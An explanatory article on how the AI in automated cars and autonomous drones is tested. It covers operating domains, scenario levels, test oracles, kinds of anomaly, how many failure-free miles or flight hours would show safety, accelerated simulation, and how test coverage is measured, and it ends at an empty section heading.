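# Testing the AI in self-driving cars and drones before and after deployment

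## What is tested, and what counts as an anomaly

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole task of driving without a human driver. Robotaxis and driverless shuttles run on such systems. An autonomous drone is an unmanned aircraft whose software plans and flies its path without a pilot steering. Before either enters service, its developer tests the software in many situations to find and correct faults, using calculation, simulation, test tracks or closed airfields, and finally real traffic or airspace. Testing continues after release because vehicles in service meet situations that nobody tested beforehand. Driver assistance systems, which are distinct from ADSs, also steer and brake, but under the EU rules published on EUR-Lex, the driver remains responsible.

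### From the sensors to the wheels and rotors

*AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025), a report by the International Transport Forum (ITF), an intergovernmental think tank, divides driving into perception, planning and control. A self-driving car senses its surroundings with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Perception software turns the raw signals into a list of objects, each with a type, position and speed, and locates the car on a map. Prediction software estimates where those objects will be over the next few seconds. Planning software then chooses a manoeuvre, such as a lane change, and a path and speed for it. Control software converts the path into steering, throttle and brake commands. These steps repeat many times a second.

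Learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on examples, are most established in perception, where neural networks detect pedestrians and lane markings in camera images. Developers often use learned components for prediction too. Planning tends to combine them with hand-written rules, and control usually uses conventional formulas.

A drone has a similar chain with different weak points. Satellite positioning, a barometer, cameras and an inertial unit (accelerometers and gyroscopes) feed a program that estimates position, speed and tilt. Other software detects obstacles or a landing place and plans a path in three dimensions, and a flight controller sets the speed of each rotor. As in a car, the learned parts mostly handle images, although Bolck, Merkli and colleagues describe advances in AI for decisions and control as well as sensing in *LINA's testing infrastructure enables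 AI to take-off in unmanned aerial vehicles (UAVs)*. Unlike a car, which can often stop when in difficulty, a multirotor drone has to keep its rotors turning until it lands, so an error in its tilt estimate can bring it down within seconds.

An end-to-end network replaces most of this chain with one trained model that turns sensor data into a path or into steering and braking commands. Some designs also produce intermediate outputs, such as a map of detected objects. When a modular car mishandles a cyclist, an engineer can check whether perception missed the cyclist or planning responded wrongly after perception detected them. With an end-to-end network that has no intermediate outputs, the engineer can judge only the final path or commands.

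### Why reading the code does not settle the matter

A programmer who writes a braking rule writes the behaviour down, and a reviewer can read the line and work out when the car will brake. The program text of a neural network is short and general. A typical unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a constant and passes on the result if it is positive:

y = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Training adjusts the weights w and the constants b, often many millions of them, until the outputs on labelled examples are close to the labels. A reviewer can confirm that the program computes this formula correctly without knowing whether it will label a cyclist at dusk as "cyclist". Counting the lines of code that the tests execute does not help much either, because processing a single photograph runs nearly all of them.

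ITF likewise notes that even when an algorithm is fully visible, its designer may be unable to explain its outputs. The report also warns that AI code may rewrite itself after certification, so that the certificate describes a different system, but this applies only to systems that keep learning in service. If the manufacturer freezes the weights at release, behaviour changes through software updates, which an authority can track. The approval form in UN Regulation No. 157, the rules for automated lane keeping published by the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), has a field for the software version.

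Code review is still useful for the conventional parts of the chain and the program around the network. To test the trained network itself, engineers have to run it and examine its outputs, which raises the problem of choosing which situations to test.

### Operating conditions and scenarios

The first limit on that choice is the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the developer designed the system to operate. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), the EU's rules for approving fully automated vehicles, the ODD includes restrictions on environment, geography and time of day, as well as road and traffic features. A lane-keeping system's ODD might be motorways at up to 60 km/h in dry weather. A survey drone's might be daylight, wind below 10 m/s and heights below 120 m. If the lane-keeping system crashes in heavy snow,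 the engineers first need to know why it was running outside its ODD. The edges of the ODD therefore need their own tests. *Minimum Critical Test Scenario Set Selection for Autonomous Vehicles*, a 2025 article from Budapest, sorts operating environments into motorways, rural roads and urban areas, and has testers ask whether the vehicle can handle moving from one to another.

Within the ODD, testers work with scenarios, which describe how a situation unfolds over time. *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018) proposed three levels of detail because different stages of development have conflicting requirements. Experts discussing hazards need plain language, while a test rig needs exact numbers. A functional scenario describes the situation in words. A logical scenario replaces the words with parameters and gives a range for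 each, along with probability distributions and conditions linking the parameters where possible. A concrete scenario gives each parameter a single value. Some later work adds a fourth, "abstract" level between the functional and the logical (*1001 Ways of Scenario Generation for Testing of Self-driving Cars*, 2023), but this section needs only the original three.

The functional scenario for a car cutting in reads, "On a straight, dry motorway, a slower car in the next lane moves into the lane of the car under test, close ahead of it, and may then brake." UNECE lists the parameters that describe such a manoeuvre, including the initial speeds, the gap, the sideways speed and the deceleration. The ranges below are illustrative and do not come from any regulation.

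| Parameter | Logical scenario | Concrete scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the car under test | 40 to 60 km/h | 60 km/h |
| Speed of the other car (always the lower) | 20 to 50 km/h | 40 km/h |
| Gap when the other car's drift becomes noticeable | 5 to 50 m | 11 m |
| Sideways speed of the other car | 0.5 to 1.5 m/s | 1.0 m/s |
| Deceleration of the other car | 0 to 4 m/s² | 0 m/s² |

With steps of 5 km/h, 1 m, 0.25 m/s and 0.5 m/s², the ranges in even this small example contain 60,030 concrete scenarios, before anyone adds rain, a bend or a third vehicle. Coverage is how much of such a space the tests have exercised, and it has its own measures. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) notes that engineers can build each concrete scenario as a simulation or as a physical test. The scenario does not specify how the car under test responds, so it does not determine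 the outcome.

### Deciding whether the car did the right thing

A scenario becomes a test case only when someone adds the expected behaviour. The test oracle is the rule that decides whether the system's behaviour is right or wrong. Some oracles are simple arithmetic. For example, Regulation No. 157, as reproduced in the legal database Lexploria, sets a minimum following distance equal to speed multiplied by a time gap. At 60 km/h (16.67 m/s), the time gap is 1.6 s, so the minimum distance is 26.7 m.

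That rule doesn't help at the moment of the cut-in, because the other driver has just reduced the gap to 11 m. A better oracle is whether a competent and careful human could have avoided a collision, and UNECE provides a simple model of such a driver. The modelled driver notices the other car once it has drifted 0.375 m from the centre of its lane, takes 0.4 s to judge the risk and needs another 0.75 s to start braking. The braking then builds up over 0.6 s to 0.774 g, about 7.6 m/s². In the model, the situation counts as dangerous when the time to collision, the gap divided by the closing speed, is below 2 s.

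In the concrete case, the closing speed is 20 km/h, or 5.56 m/s, and the initial gap is 11 m, so the time to collision is 11 / 5.56 = 1.98 s, just inside the danger zone. The gap shrinks by 6.4 m during the 1.15 s before braking, by 2.9 m while braking force builds up, and by another 0.7 m before the speeds match. The total is 10.0 m, so the modelled driver avoids the collision by 1 m, and an ADS that hits the other car fails the test.

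If the only change is that the other car brakes gently, at 1 m/s², from the moment its drift becomes noticeable, the modelled driver needs 12.7 m but has 11 m. Under this oracle the collision is unpreventable, so an ADS that crashes has not failed in the same sense. The verdict therefore depends on the driver model as much as on the car, and with a slower-reacting model, more crashes would count as unpreventable.

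Other requirements cannot be checked by calculation. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (Op den Camp and de Gelder, 2025) cites a clause in the same regulation under which the system "shall aim" to keep the vehicle stable in its lane so that it does not confuse other road users. The clause has no strict measure, so the manufacturer has to show how the system behaves and an assessor has to judge it.

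How engineers run a test also affects what an oracle can judge. In an open-loop test, they feed recorded inputs to the network and compare its outputs with labels or with what a human driver did. For example, they could replay a video of the cut-in and check in which frame the network first detects the other car. The network's outputs do not change the recording. In a closed-loop test, the outputs move the vehicle, in a simulator or in reality, and so change the next input. Late braking brings the other car closer in the next frame, and a small steering error can grow as each new image shows the road from a slightly worse position. Open-loop tests are easy to run and repeat, and they suit perception, but they cannot show whether a vehicle recovers from its own mistakes. Such recovery is much of what a tester wants to know about a drone in gusty wind, where every correction alters the next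 measurement.

### Four kinds of anomaly

An anomaly is anything in the system's behaviour, or in what it encounters, that departs from what the developer specified or expected. There are at least four kinds, and they need different repairs. The examples below are invented.

The most familiar kind of anomaly is a coding defect. For example, one module in a car sends speed in kilometres per hour and another reads it as metres per second, so 60 km/h is treated as 216 km/h. In a drone, a 32-bit microsecond counter returns to zero after 71.6 minutes, which makes the program compute a negative time step and causes the height estimate to jump. A programmer can find the faulty line, correct it and show that the error is gone.

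A trained network can also give a wrong output on an ordinary input. For example, a self-driving car might miss a pedestrian on a marked crossing on a clear day, even though its training data included thousands of similar pedestrians. A drone's landing software might label a pond as flat ground in good light. In these cases the code runs as the programmer intended, so there is no faulty line to correct. Engineers can retrain the network with more examples, but retraining changes many weights and may make some previously correct outputs wrong.

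An unfamiliar input also counts as an anomaly, whether or not the system handles it correctly. Examples are a lorry lying on its side across the road, or fresh snow with no visible texture below a drone that navigates by the texture of the ground. A runtime monitor, which is software that checks the system during operation, may be able to flag such an input before it leads to harm.

A gap in the specification is harder to see from test results. Suppose the specification requires a car to stop in its lane whenever it is uncertain, and the car stops across the exit of a fire station. Or suppose it requires a drone that loses its radio link to fly home in a straight line at a fixed height, and the drone flies through the path of a rescue helicopter. Both would pass any test whose oracle came from the same specification. To fix the gap, people first have to decide what the system should have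 done.

In EU law, the European Commission makes a related distinction between "functional safety", which concerns hazards that arise from malfunctions, and "operational safety", which concerns hazards without a system fault, such as a missed detection, fog or foreseeable misuse. Coding defects are a matter of functional safety, and most of the other cases are a matter of operational safety. A single accident can have more than one kind of cause. A crash into the overturned lorry, for example, may involve both an unfamiliar input and a specification that did not cover obstacles of that shape.

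### Approval, registration and the cycle of correction

Before a car model goes on sale, an authority certifies that it meets the rules, a step called type approval. Registration comes later and enters an individual vehicle in a public register, but does not certify its software. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) refers to both steps in describing a small-series scheme, which allows up to 1,500 registrations a year for each approved type. Australia issues no type approvals, as its representative noted in the meeting reports that GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reproduces.

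Drone registration mainly records who owns or operates a drone. Under the EU's drone regulation, (EU) 2019/947, most operators register themselves rather than their drones, giving contact details and, where the law requires insurance, a policy number. Only drones whose design needs certification are registered individually. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration's registration of small drones records the owner and, for non-recreational use, the make and model of each aircraft. Neither procedure includes a test of the flight software. When authorities examine a drone's design or a risky operation, they do so in separate certification or authorisation procedures.

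Op den Camp and de Gelder set out how testing leads to approval for cars. The developer describes the ODD, draws relevant scenarios from databases and divides them between simulation, test track and public road. The results go into a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough for its intended use, and the authority uses the safety case to decide on approval. Monitoring follows approval. A draft UN regulation on automated driving, still awaiting adoption in October 2026, would require manufacturers to monitor performance continuously and equip vehicles to record safety-relevant data (UN News, 2026).

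When monitoring turns up an anomaly, engineers work out which kind it is and correct the code, retrain the network, rewrite the specification or narrow the ODD. They then repeat earlier tests, called regression tests, to see whether the change broke something that used to work, and add the new situation to the test set. The corrected software may reach the vehicles by remote update. If the change affects what the authority approved, the authority also needs to review the approval. Monitoring is the least settled part of this cycle. Op den Camp and de Gelder leave the method for continuous safety assessment to CERTAIN, a European research project that runs until 2028.

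## How much driving or flying would show that a system is safe

The most direct evidence that a system is safe is a long record of driving or flying without an accident. How long the record must be depends on how rare accidents are and how sure the assessor wants to be. If no accidents happen during the test, the assessor can calculate the required length with a short formula.

### The distance without a failure

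Suppose a car has a probability R of failing in any given mile, where a failure is whatever event the assessor counts, such as a death or a crash. If the miles are independent of one another, the probability of driving n miles without a failure is (1 − R)ⁿ, which for small R is very close to e^(−Rn). The assessor wants a distance so long that a car with a failure rate of R or worse would probably not complete it cleanly. For a required confidence C, the chance of a clean run must be at most 1 − C:

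e^(−Rn) ≤ 1 − C, so n ≥ −ln(1 − C) / R

At 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is 2.996, so the distance is about three divided by the failure rate.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, applied this reasoning to American road deaths. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so R is 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ and n is 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. The required distance depends heavily on the confidence level. At 50%, which the car industry sometimes uses for components, the formula gives 64 million miles, and at 99% it gives 422 million.

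The benchmark has changed little since. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026), from the US road safety regulator, puts the rate for 2025 at 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, down from 1.19 in 2024. The distance needed for 95% confidence is then 272 million miles. NHTSA projects a rate of 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026, which would raise the distance to 303 million, but a single winter quarter is a poor benchmark. In 2014, the first-quarter rate was also 0.99, but the full-year rate was 1.08.

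For a drone, the natural unit is usually the flight hour. To show with 95% confidence that a drone loses control less than once in 10,000 hours, an operator needs about 30,000 flight hours (2.996 × 10,000) without a loss of control. That is about 72,000 flights of 25 minutes each. Ten drones, each flying eight hours a day, would take just over a year.

The 95% confidence level describes the test, not the probability that the car is safe. A car exactly as dangerous as the average human driver would cause three deaths in 275 million miles on average, and would have a 5% chance of causing none and passing the test. Safer cars often fail too. A car twice as safe as human drivers has only a 22% chance of passing, and one ten times as safe has a 74% chance. An assessor can make the test more forgiving by deciding in advance to allow one death, but the required distance then rises to about 435 million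 miles.

Kalra and Paddock also asked how far a fleet that has some failures would have to drive to measure its failure rate, or to show that the rate is lower than human drivers'. The more events the fleet records, the more precise the measured rate. To know the rate to within 20%, at 95% confidence, the fleet must record (1.96 / 0.2)² = 96 events. At the human death rate, it would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to record 96 deaths. The times in the table are for the same fleet of 100 cars.

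| What the driving has to show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than this, with no failures in the test | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
| Rate 20% better than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

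If the improvement over human drivers were 5% instead of 20%, the distance for deaths in the last row would be 215 billion miles. Crashes and injuries are much easier to measure, but the human figures are less reliable because people do not report every crash. Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that 60% of crashes and 25% of injuries go unreported.

These times are for a test fleet before release. A commercial fleet of 3,000 cars, each driving 100 miles a day, would cover 275 million miles in two and a half years, but the public would already be exposed to the risk. Crash rates observed in such fleets are a separate kind of evidence.

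### What the formula assumes

The derivation multiplies the same probability n times, which is correct only if each mile is independent of the others. Deaths are not quite independent, since one crash can kill several people. Software failures can also cluster, because a car that misreads one stretch of roadworks is likely to misread the next. In the extreme case where failures always come in runs of ten consecutive miles, a clean record of 275 million miles amounts to only 27.5 million independent trials, and the assessor needs ten times the distance. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) considers an assessor who doubts that successive miles are independent, and finds that consecutive failures call for more further testing than the same number of scattered ones. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference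 Problems* (2025), Salako and Muhammad review work reporting that even small departures from independence can significantly affect the conclusions.

The formula also assumes that R stays constant, so the software must not change during the test. Developers usually update their software many times over 275 million miles. Strictly speaking, each update restarts the count unless the developer can show that the new version is at least as safe as the old one.

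The test miles have to resemble the miles that the vehicle will drive in service. A million miles on dry motorways are weak evidence of safety on city streets in the rain. The human benchmark has a similar problem, because the national death rate mixes all roads, weather and vehicles. Kalra and Paddock point out that leaving out motorcycles, whose riders die at about 20 times the overall rate, would lower the benchmark and lengthen the test. For aircraft, Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, observe that a rate per flight may be more sensible than a rate per hour, because flight-control failures are most likely at take-off and landing. A delivery drone that lands every 15 minutes and a survey drone that stays up for an hour could have the same failure rate per hour but quite different risks per landing.

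### Littlewood and Strigini's limit

The cost of testing rises in proportion to the reliability claimed, and for some systems the claim is extreme. The usual figure for civil airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini asked how much failure-free testing can support a claim of that kind. They used Bayesian statistics, which treats the unknown failure rate as uncertain, gives it a "prior" distribution before the test and updates that to a "posterior" distribution afterwards. For an observer who starts with no particular opinion about the rate, they found that after t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of surviving a further t hours is:

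t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half, so a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failing. The drone that has flown 30,000 hours without a failure has an even chance of flying another 30,000, and a 75% chance of flying another 10,000. A system would have to run for a billion hours without failing, about 114,000 years, to have an even chance of running for another billion.

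A short test without failures adds little to the confidence of someone who already believes a system is safe. Littlewood and Strigini consider someone who wants a 50% chance that a system will run for a million hours without failure, but who will test it for only 1,000 hours. In one of their examples, this person must already believe that the chance of a million failure-free hours is 45.8%, and the test raises that belief to 50%.

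Fixing faults as they appear does not get around the limit. In one command and control system, debugging up to the 40th failure took 22 times the mean time to failter then achieved. By the 130th failure, it had taken 70 times the mean. The ratio rose because frequent faults show up early, so later repairs fix rarer faults and remove less risk. Data on some large systems showed that about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution. A repair may also introduce a new fault, and the only direct evidence that it has not is another long period of operation.

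In their view, better statistics cannot solve this because there is too little evidence. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports a similar position in IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, which recommends statistical testing but acknowledges that it can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. One alternative is to design the system so that its safety depends less on the complex software. Littlewood and Strigini describe British nuclear guidelines under which nobody may assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so designers add separate safety mechanisms. The equivalent in a car would be a simple, independent system that stops it when the main software fails.

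The billion-hour figure is far stricter than the human benchmark for cars. At 25 mph, one death per 92 million miles is one per 3.7 million hours. The limit is therefore less of an obstacle to showing that a system is as safe as human drivers than to showing that it is as safe as airliners, although aiming to be 100 times safer than human drivers would remove much of that difference.

### Putting earlier evidence into the calculation

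Before road testing begins, developers already have simulation results, track tests and analyses of the backup systems. Bayesian statistics can include this evidence in the prior, but a full prior needs a probability for every possible failure rate, and few assessors could defend so much detail. With conservative Bayesian inference (CBI), the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports. Of all the priors that fit those beliefs, the method then uses the one that gives the least favourable conclusion.

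Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply CBI to self-driving cars. Their assessor has a prior confidence θ that the car meets an engineering goal G, a failure rate well below the limit R that the test has to demonstrate. If the test is free of failures, the least favourable prior puts probability θ exactly at G and the remaining 1 − θ just above R. The posterior confidence that the rate is within the limit is then:

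C = θe^(−Gn) / [θe^(−Gn) + (1 − θ)e^(−Rn)]

Solving for the distance gives:

n = ln[C(1 − θ) / ((1 − C)θ)] / (R − G)

Zhao and colleagues set R at the human rate of 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per mile and G at a hundredth of that rate. The 10% and 90% rows below are their results, and the other two rows follow from the same formula.

| Confidence before road testing that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers | Miles without a death needed for 95% confidence that it is at least as safe |
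|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | 0 |

Assuming a prior confidence, θ, of 90% reduces the required driving by about 206 million miles compared with RAND's calculation. This assumption most needs defending, because the driving only raises the assessor's confidence from 90% to 95%. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing θ on how often similar systems, verified in a similar way, turned out to be free of safety faults. They see the strongest case for a high θ in simple backup systems that do not use machine learning, because engineers can verify those by established methods. A θ of 90% looks hard to justify for the driving network itself, because there are few comparable systems and their histories are short.

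The same arithmetic works for the drone. If the operator is 90% confident that the drone loses control no more than once in 100,000 hours, it needs about 8,300 flight hours without a loss of control, rather than 30,000, to support the claim of no more than one loss in 10,000 hours. If the operator is only 10% confident, it needs about 57,000 hours.

The engineering goal also limits what the test can prove, because an assessor who has stated no belief about rates below G cannot use this method to claim a rate below G, however far the car drives. A third assumption is a floor under the failure rate, which Zhao and colleagues put at one death in 10¹⁵ miles to allow for events such as a burst tyre. The floor has little effect if there have been no deaths, but a large effect after one. For a claim of 4.12 deaths per billion miles and a θ of 90%, the formula above gives a requirement of 186 million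 miles without a death. After one death, the requirement rises to 3.88 billion miles, because the least favourable prior now places the "safe" 90% of the probability at the floor. A death is almost impossible there, so the one that occurred is strong evidence for the unsafe alternative.

CBI can also handle a software update. Suppose version A has driven 69 million miles without a death, which is just enough at a θ of 90%. If the assessor is certain that version B is no worse, B needs no further driving. With 99% certainty, B needs about 19 million miles without a death. With 80% certainty, it needs about 170 million, more than A did, because the assessor has strong evidence about A's design but only a moderately trusted comparison between B and A. The same figures apply when a car moves to a new city. Regression tests would therefore save about 150 million miles of driving if they could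 raise the assessor's certainty from 80% to 99%.

Whether a prior is conservative depends on the claim being assessed. The least favourable prior for an upper limit on the failure rate, for example, is not the least favourable for the average rate. Zhao and colleagues show that reusing a prior from one claim for another produces optimistic errors. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, find that even a cautious analysis can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions if the logs don't distinguish between types of failure. They consider a runtime monitor that either accepts the car's planned path or intervenes. In their example, 50,000 decisions include two needless interventions and two missed dangers, which a coarse log would record only as four failures.

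### Why random simulation is slow

Simulated miles are cheaper than real ones and put nobody at risk, so an obvious answer to the shortage of evidence is to simulate traffic at random and count the crashes. This is called Monte Carlo simulation. If the true probability of a crash in one run is p, then N runs produce about Np crashes, and the relative error of the estimate (its standard error divided by p) is:

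√[(1 − p) / (Np)] ≈ 1 / √(Np)

Estimating p, the probability of a crash in one run, with a relative error of 10% requires about 100 crashes. If p is one in a million, that means 100 million runs. At 30 seconds of simulated driving per run, a simulator running in real time would need 95 years, or about five weeks on 1,000 machines, and nearly all of that time would go to uneventful runs. The developer would have to repeat the runs for the next software version.

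### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes dangerous situations more frequent in the simulation and then corrects for having done so. Let f(x) be the probability of situation x in real traffic and g(x) its probability in the altered simulation. Each crash counts with a weight of f(x)/g(x), and the estimate is:

p̂ = (1/N) × Σ I(xᵢ) f(xᵢ) / g(xᵢ)

Here I(xᵢ) is 1 if run i ends in a crash and 0 otherwise. The estimate equals the true p on average for any g that gives nonzero probability to every situation in which the car can crash.

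Suppose that very close cut-ins make up one in 10,000 encounters in real traffic, and that the car under test crashes in 1% of them and in no other encounters. Its true crash probability is then one in a million per encounter. If the engineers make close cut-ins half of all simulated encounters, each crash has a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002. In 20,000 runs they would see about 10,000 close cut-ins and 100 crashes, giving an estimate of 100 × 0.0002 / 20,000 = 0.000001. The relative error is about 10%. Ordinary simulation would need 100 million runs, 5,000 times as many, to reach the same relative error.

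The saving depends on knowing which encounters are dangerous. Suppose the car also has an unknown fault that rarely causes a crash in an ordinary encounter. Those encounters have a weight of 0.9999 / 0.5, or about 2, so a single such crash would raise the estimate a hundredfold. More probably, no such crash would occur in 20,000 runs, and the engineers would report a figure that is too low without being able to tell from the results. Search methods that only look for failures do not need these weights, but they do not estimate how often failures occur.

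In practice engineers rarely know a good g in advance, so the software has to learn one. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, tested a complete driving system, including its learned perception, in simulated motorway traffic. They modelled the surrounding drivers on recorded human driving. They used the cross-entropy method, which runs a batch of simulations, picks out the most dangerous ones and shifts the sampling towards similar situations for the next batch. They reported speed-ups of 2 to 20 times over plain Monte Carlo simulation.

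*Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles* (Nature, 2023) reported far larger gains. Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and reward, and it works poorly when almost every moment of the training data is uneventful. Feng, Sun and colleagues removed the uneventful moments and joined up the critical ones, and so trained simulated cars to make a dangerous manoeuvre when the tester would learn most from it. They then drove a real automated car among these simulated cars on physical test tracks, and reported evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than under natural traffic conditions. These figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, because plain simulation needs more runs as crashes get rarer, so the same technique shows a larger speed-up on a safer car.

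### When the traffic model is wrong

All these estimates assume that f, the model of real traffic, is accurate. If close cut-ins actually occur three times in 10,000 encounters, the true crash probability in the example is three in a million, but the simulation will still converge on one in a million. More runs narrow the error bar around this wrong estimate, and a faster method produces the same estimate sooner.

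Small errors in the model can have large effects because crashes come from the extreme behavior it describes. Suppose engineers model the braking of the car in front as a normal distribution with a mean of 2 m/s² and a standard deviation of 1 m/s². Braking harder than 6 m/s² then has a probability of 3.2 in 100,000. If the true standard deviation is 1.2 m/s², the probability is 43 in 100,000, more than 13 times as high. Recordings of ordinary traffic contain few examples of such hard braking, so engineers might not notice the error. People may also drive differently around an automated car than around the human drivers in the recordings. For example, they may cut in more often because they expect the automated car to give way.

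Salako and Muhammad note that accelerated methods typically depend on validated simulation models, detailed failure data or fully specified priors. With importance sampling, engineers can check the simulation model without running new simulations, by recalculating the weights of the crashes they already have under a different traffic model. If the rate of close cut-ins is changed to three in 10,000, each of the 100 crashes has a weight of 0.0006, and the estimate becomes three in a million. If plausible traffic models give estimates that differ by a factor of ten, a quoted error of 10% greatly understates the uncertainty.

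## How coverage of situations is measured

Coverage measures give the percentage of a chosen set of situations that the tests have exercised. They can reveal gaps that total miles or flight hours don't show, since even a long record may not include a single pedestrian in the rain at night. The choice of set affects the percentage as much as the tests do.

The cut-in example had 60,030 concrete scenarios. With coarser steps (10 km/h for the speeds, 5 m for the gap, 0.5 m/s for the sideways speed and 1 m/s² for the deceleration), it has only 1,350. A developer who runs those 1,350 has covered 100% of the coarse grid but only 2.2% of the fine one. If the car fails only at gaps between 11 and 14 m, tests on the coarse grid miss the fault.

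*Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024) adopts two conditions that researchers at the University of York proposed for a usable measure. The measure has to produce a percentage, and 100% has to be achievable in practice. Distance driven doesn't qualify because it has no upper limit, and neither does the number of faults found, because nobody knows the total.

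### Checklists of operating conditions

The simplest list of conditions to cover comes from the operational design domain (ODD), and an engineer ticks off each condition when a test includes it. Two international standards help with the wording. ISO 34503 sets out a taxonomy of operating conditions, and ISO 34504 lists matching tags for scenarios.

De Gelder and colleagues turn the checklist into a formula. They sort scenarios into categories, such as "cut-in", and attach tags, such as "actor at left". If N(L, C) is the number of scenarios in category C with tag L, and n is the number wanted for each combination, then:

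coverage = Σ min(n, N(L, C)) / (n × number of tags × number of categories)

Because of the minimum, a thousand examples of one combination cannot make up for the absence of another.

They tried the formula on highD, a dataset of more than 40,000 km of driving that drones filmed at six places on German motorways. They treated each of 109,986 vehicles in turn as the car under test, extracted over 200,000 scenarios in 10 categories and applied 18 tags. Every combination had at least 10 examples, so coverage was 100% for n = 10. For n = 100, coverage calculated from their counts is 96.6%, mainly because few cars changed lanes while another vehicle was right beside them or also changing lanes. The tags describe vehicle types, positions, speeds and manoeuvres, but not rain or darkness, so even 100% coverage would not show whether the data include either.

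At least one of the ten categories applied at about 75% of the moments in the recordings. Adding a single category, for driving with no vehicle ahead, raised the figure to 100% without any new data or tests. Two very broad categories, "driving on a motorway" and "driving on another road", would also have reached 100%, but would have been nearly useless to a tester. Software that detects scenarios where there are none can also raise the figure.

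A scenario can count towards coverage even if its record is incomplete, for example because the path of a nearby car is missing. De Gelder and colleagues treat completeness as a separate question. They also distinguish the operational design domain (ODD) from the conditions the vehicle meets in service, and leave the gap between the two to future research. Developers can also apply a checklist to training data. *What Did I Learn?* (2025) proposes counting the kinds of road context in a path-planning network's training data.

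### Grids and combinations

A grid of conditions shows which combinations the tests covered, which a checklist of single conditions does not. *AXE* (2026), a technical report from a challenge for end-to-end driving networks, sorts driving clips by the car's forward motion, its sideways motion and the road users around it, which gives 6 × 5 × 8 = 240 cells. The team used the grid to find cells that one dataset covered thinly, then took clips for just those cells from another pool of recordings.

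The number of cells grows quickly with more factors. Suppose a delivery drone's landing depends on ten factors, such as wind speed, light, ground texture and payload, and engineers choose five values for each. That gives 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 combinations. At one minute per simulated landing, a single simulator would need 18.6 years to run them all.

Combinatorial coverage, also called t-way coverage, requires only that every combination of values of any t parameters occurs in at least one test. For t = 2, ten parameters with five values each form 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs, and each pair has 5 × 5 = 25 combinations of values, so there are 1,125 value pairs to cover. Each test covers 45 of them, one for each pair of parameters, so the suite needs at least 1,125 / 45 = 25 tests. It needs somewhat more than that, because 25 tests can cover every value pair only when there are at most six five-valued parameters.

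| What the suite has to cover | Number of items | Items in one test | Lower limit on tests | Average coverage from 100 random tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single values | 50 | 10 | 5 | almost 100% |
| Value pairs | 1,125 | 45 | 25 | 98% |
| Value triples | 15,000 | 120 | 125 | 55% |
| All ten parameters together | 9,765,625 | 1 | 9,765,625 | 0.001% |

The same 100 landings thus give a coverage of 98%, 55% or 0.001%, depending on how it is measured. Stopping at pairs or triples of conditions makes sense if most faults occur when only two or three conditions coincide. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (Mühlenstädt and Bause, 2026) reports that developers mostly measure coverage for one factor at a time or for combinations of two or three.

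### Rain, night and a pedestrian

Suppose a car has to detect a pedestrian at least 30 m away to stop in time. On a dry day it detects pedestrians at 60 m. Rain reduces this distance by 20 m and darkness by 25 m. The car can stop in time in the rain (40 m) and in the dark (35 m), but on a rainy night it detects the pedestrian at 15 m, which is too late.

A test suite might contain one drive on an empty road in daytime rain, one on an empty road on a dry night, and one past a pedestrian on a dry day. It covers 100% of the single values, because rain, dry weather, day, night, a pedestrian and an empty road each occur at least once. It covers 9 of the 12 possible pairs of values, or 75%, because it doesn't include rain at night, a pedestrian in the rain or a pedestrian at night.

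A pairwise check would reveal these gaps, but a suite can cover every pair of conditions and still miss the fault, which needs a pedestrian in the rain at night. Four tests cover all 12 pairs: a rainy night with no pedestrian, a pedestrian in daytime rain, a pedestrian on a dry night, and a dry day with no pedestrian. None of them combines all three conditions. Only three-way coverage, which here takes all eight combinations, guarantees a test that does. If the fault also required dark clothing, even a suite with full three-way coverage could miss it.

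The tag formula has the same weakness. It pairs each tag with a scenario category, so "rain" and "night" could both reach full coverage for pedestrian crossings without occurring in the same crossing. Engineers can make up for this by adding a combined tag, but they first have to suspect that the two conditions make each other worse.

### Sorting recorded drives with trees and graphs

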